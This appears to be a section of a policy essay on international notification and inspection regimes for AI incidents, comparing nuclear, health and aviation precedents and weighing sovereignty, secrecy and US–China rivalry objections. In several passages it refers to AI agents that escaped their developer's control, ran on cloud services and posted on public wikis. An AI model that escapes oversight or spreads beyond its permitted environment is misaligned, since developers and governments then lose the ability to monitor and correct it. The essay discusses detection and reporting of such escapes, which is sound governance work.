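Governments accept a duty to notify more readily than they accept inspections. They agreed on the nuclear accident conventions within five months of Chernobyl, while negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade. Nearly every country has accepted routine inspections for chemical weapons, but most had no such weapons to give up, and inspections of undeclared places remain rare.

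Countries with the most to inspect have often accepted the least inspection. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, can choose which of their nuclear sites to open to inspectors. The United States and China, where most frontier developers work, would be in a similar position on AI.

Both countries also have a veto in the Security Council, so if an AI treaty left punishment to the Council, either could block its own. International bodies have been most useful at establishing and spreading facts, and an AI body would probably have to start with that too.

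### What exists for AI

No international agreement obliges a government to tell others about an AI incident.

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. It lists 29 items that a report can contain, seven of them mandatory, such as a description of the incident and the type of harm. If several countries used it, officials could compare reports and notice that the same model had failed in two countries. But the framework only standardises what a report contains. It does not require anyone to report, and it does not set a deadline or name a recipient.

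An international network of government AI institutes has existed since November 2024. Its ten founding members include Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The institutes compare testing methods and have run joint tests of models, including agents. Their experts know each other, which would help in an emergency, but the network can neither demand access to a model nor receive reports that developers must file. Schwab and colleagues found the same weakness at national level, where almost every body that evaluates AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings.

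The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. It assesses published research and does not investigate incidents.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

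The G20 is a sensible place to try because both the United States and China belong to it. But it works by consensus, and its declarations aren't binding. The word "disclosure" is also so loose that a company could satisfy it with a blog post months after the event. A stronger compact would name a contact point in each country, adopt a test like the four health questions and set a deadline of a day or two, none of which would require inspectors or sanctions.

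Countries could instead rely on the rules of a large market to protect everyone. EU privacy law had this effect because companies that had rebuilt their data systems for Europe often used them elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI will follow the same pattern. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere while giving full documents to European officials and the minimum to others. The other replies that the safety measures in the EU code change the model itself, so customers everywhere benefit. The first argument is stronger for incident reports because they are documents. Canada would not benefit from a report to Brussels about a Canadian university unless someone forwarded it.

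### Proposals for an international AI body

Several proposals would create an organisation with more power than the current network. They differ mainly in whom it would supervise.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a body modelled on the IAEA for AI projects above a certain level of ability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. Its international inspectors would deal directly with companies. They wanted the body to concentrate on threats to humanity's survival and leave matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries. This division would be hard to apply to cases like the July attack, which threatened nobody's survival but involved the kind of model the body would supervise.

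*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international organisation check countries instead of companies. The organisation would set minimum standards and certify states whose regulators enforced them. Certified states would refuse to import products that depended on AI from uncertified states, or to sell those states advanced chips. Civil aviation works similarly. The UN's aviation agency audits national authorities, and the United States restricts airlines from countries whose authorities fall short.

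This model suits incident reporting well. National regulators would keep their powers over developers, and the organisation would check whether those regulators received reports, investigated them and warned other countries. It would need far fewer technical experts than a body that inspected every developer. The model's weakness is the trade penalty. Few governments would stop buying American AI because an auditor had criticised the Commerce Department, and the threat would work best against small countries with no frontier developers.

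The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers advanced AI likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Owners of large groups of AI chips would have to move them to declared buildings, where inspectors could monitor their use. Members could also demand challenge inspections. National authorities would carry out much of the work on their own territory. The treaty aims to prevent dangerous models rather than respond to incidents, and it would require governments to stop work that their leading companies do now.

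In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body did not recommend creating an international AI agency at that stage. It said governments might later need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious.

Nuclear safeguards in Europe are a possible model for how an international body could share work with a strong regional one. The European Commission has its own nuclear inspectors, who often visit sites together with the IAEA's. The EU's AI Office could hold similar joint inspections, using its power to evaluate models to give an international team access. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre could be the partner, but it would first need a legal right to enter a developer's systems.

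### The sovereignty objection

Governments dislike rules that let foreigners judge their decisions. The United States formally rejected the latest amendments to the health regulations, then left WHO in January 2026. The few other countries that rejected the amendments did so mainly to assert national control, according to South Centre (2025), a policy organisation of developing countries. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that international agreements can't bind an American government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity.

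This objection is strong against inspection but weaker against notification. A country that sends a notice still makes all the decisions about its own companies and laws, and it gains a claim to be notified in return. According to The Brussels Times, the Chinese company Alibaba has had an incident similar to OpenAI's. If a Chinese developer's agents entered an American hospital's computers, Washington would want to hear about it from Beijing before the computers failed.

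The United States would send more notices than it received, though, because most of the known cases so far involve American companies. Other governments might respond by restricting American products, as they restricted travel from South Africa after it reported the Omicron variant in 2021. An agreement could reduce that risk by requiring a country that restricts a model after a notice to publish its technical reasons and review them within days.

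Poorer countries have a different concern about sovereignty, which is that others will write the rules for them. Schwab and colleagues note that no African country took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. Poorer countries would have a better reason to join a reporting system if it included help for those without their own experts, as the nuclear assistance convention does.

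### The secrecy objection

Inspectors could learn a developer's training methods or help someone steal its model. Governments also worry, with some reason, that inspections could be used for spying. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather information for its own purposes.

AI is also harder to inspect than uranium. Nuclear work leaves physical traces, which is how inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration, but someone can delete a log or copy a model to another country in minutes. Schwab and colleagues report that Chatham House considers the private ownership of information about models' abilities one of the main obstacles to global coordination.

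Managed access offers a partial answer. Inspectors could work on the developer's own computers, see only the records of the incident and leave without copies. Chips are also easier to count than models. Large data centres are visible from the air and use a lot of electricity. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that AI chips occasionally save a record of the model being trained on them. Inspectors could then check the developer's account of its training against those records.

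These methods would be better at detecting large training runs than escapes. The agents on DseWiki ran on ordinary cloud services, and counting chips would not have revealed what they were doing. An incident notice could leave out much of what an inspector might want to see. A warning that agents are posting on public wikis, with the dates, the addresses they use and a telephone number, reveals almost nothing about how OpenAI trains its models.

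### Rivalry with China

The hardest objection to answer is that neither the United States nor China will expose its weaknesses to the other. A notice that a model has escaped reveals to a rival what the model can do and where the developer's defences failed. Each government may also suspect that the other reports only trivial incidents.

Rivals have agreed to notification and inspection before. The United States, the Soviet Union and China signed the nuclear notification convention on the day it opened. A year later, Washington and Moscow agreed to ban a class of missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. But both sides already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so the treaty did not decide which of them would lead. In AI, a government may believe that a few months' lead matters too much to risk.

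Experts linked to the two countries agree on some practical needs. Two Chinese experts and one from Cambridge led the report by Qiao and colleagues, and its contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and European safety groups. The report calls for coordinated incident reporting and joint response, so that a finding in one region can protect people in another. It does not represent any government's position, and agreement among experts is much easier to reach than a treaty.

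The two governments could start with a direct line between their technical offices, used only for incidents that had already reached the other's territory. The affected country would often learn of these incidents anyway, so the sender would reveal little by reporting them. Other countries could agree on broader notices without waiting for either government, but they would then depend on what foreign developers chose to tell their regulators.

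Any such arrangement would also need a way to detect incidents that go unreported. Swedish instruments revealed the Chernobyl accident, and they would have done so whatever agreements the Soviet Union had signed. The researchers who found the agents on DseWiki started with the public internet, then used log files that Leitner gave them. Governments could pay for similar searches in many countries, and an international body could ask the developer's home country about anything found.
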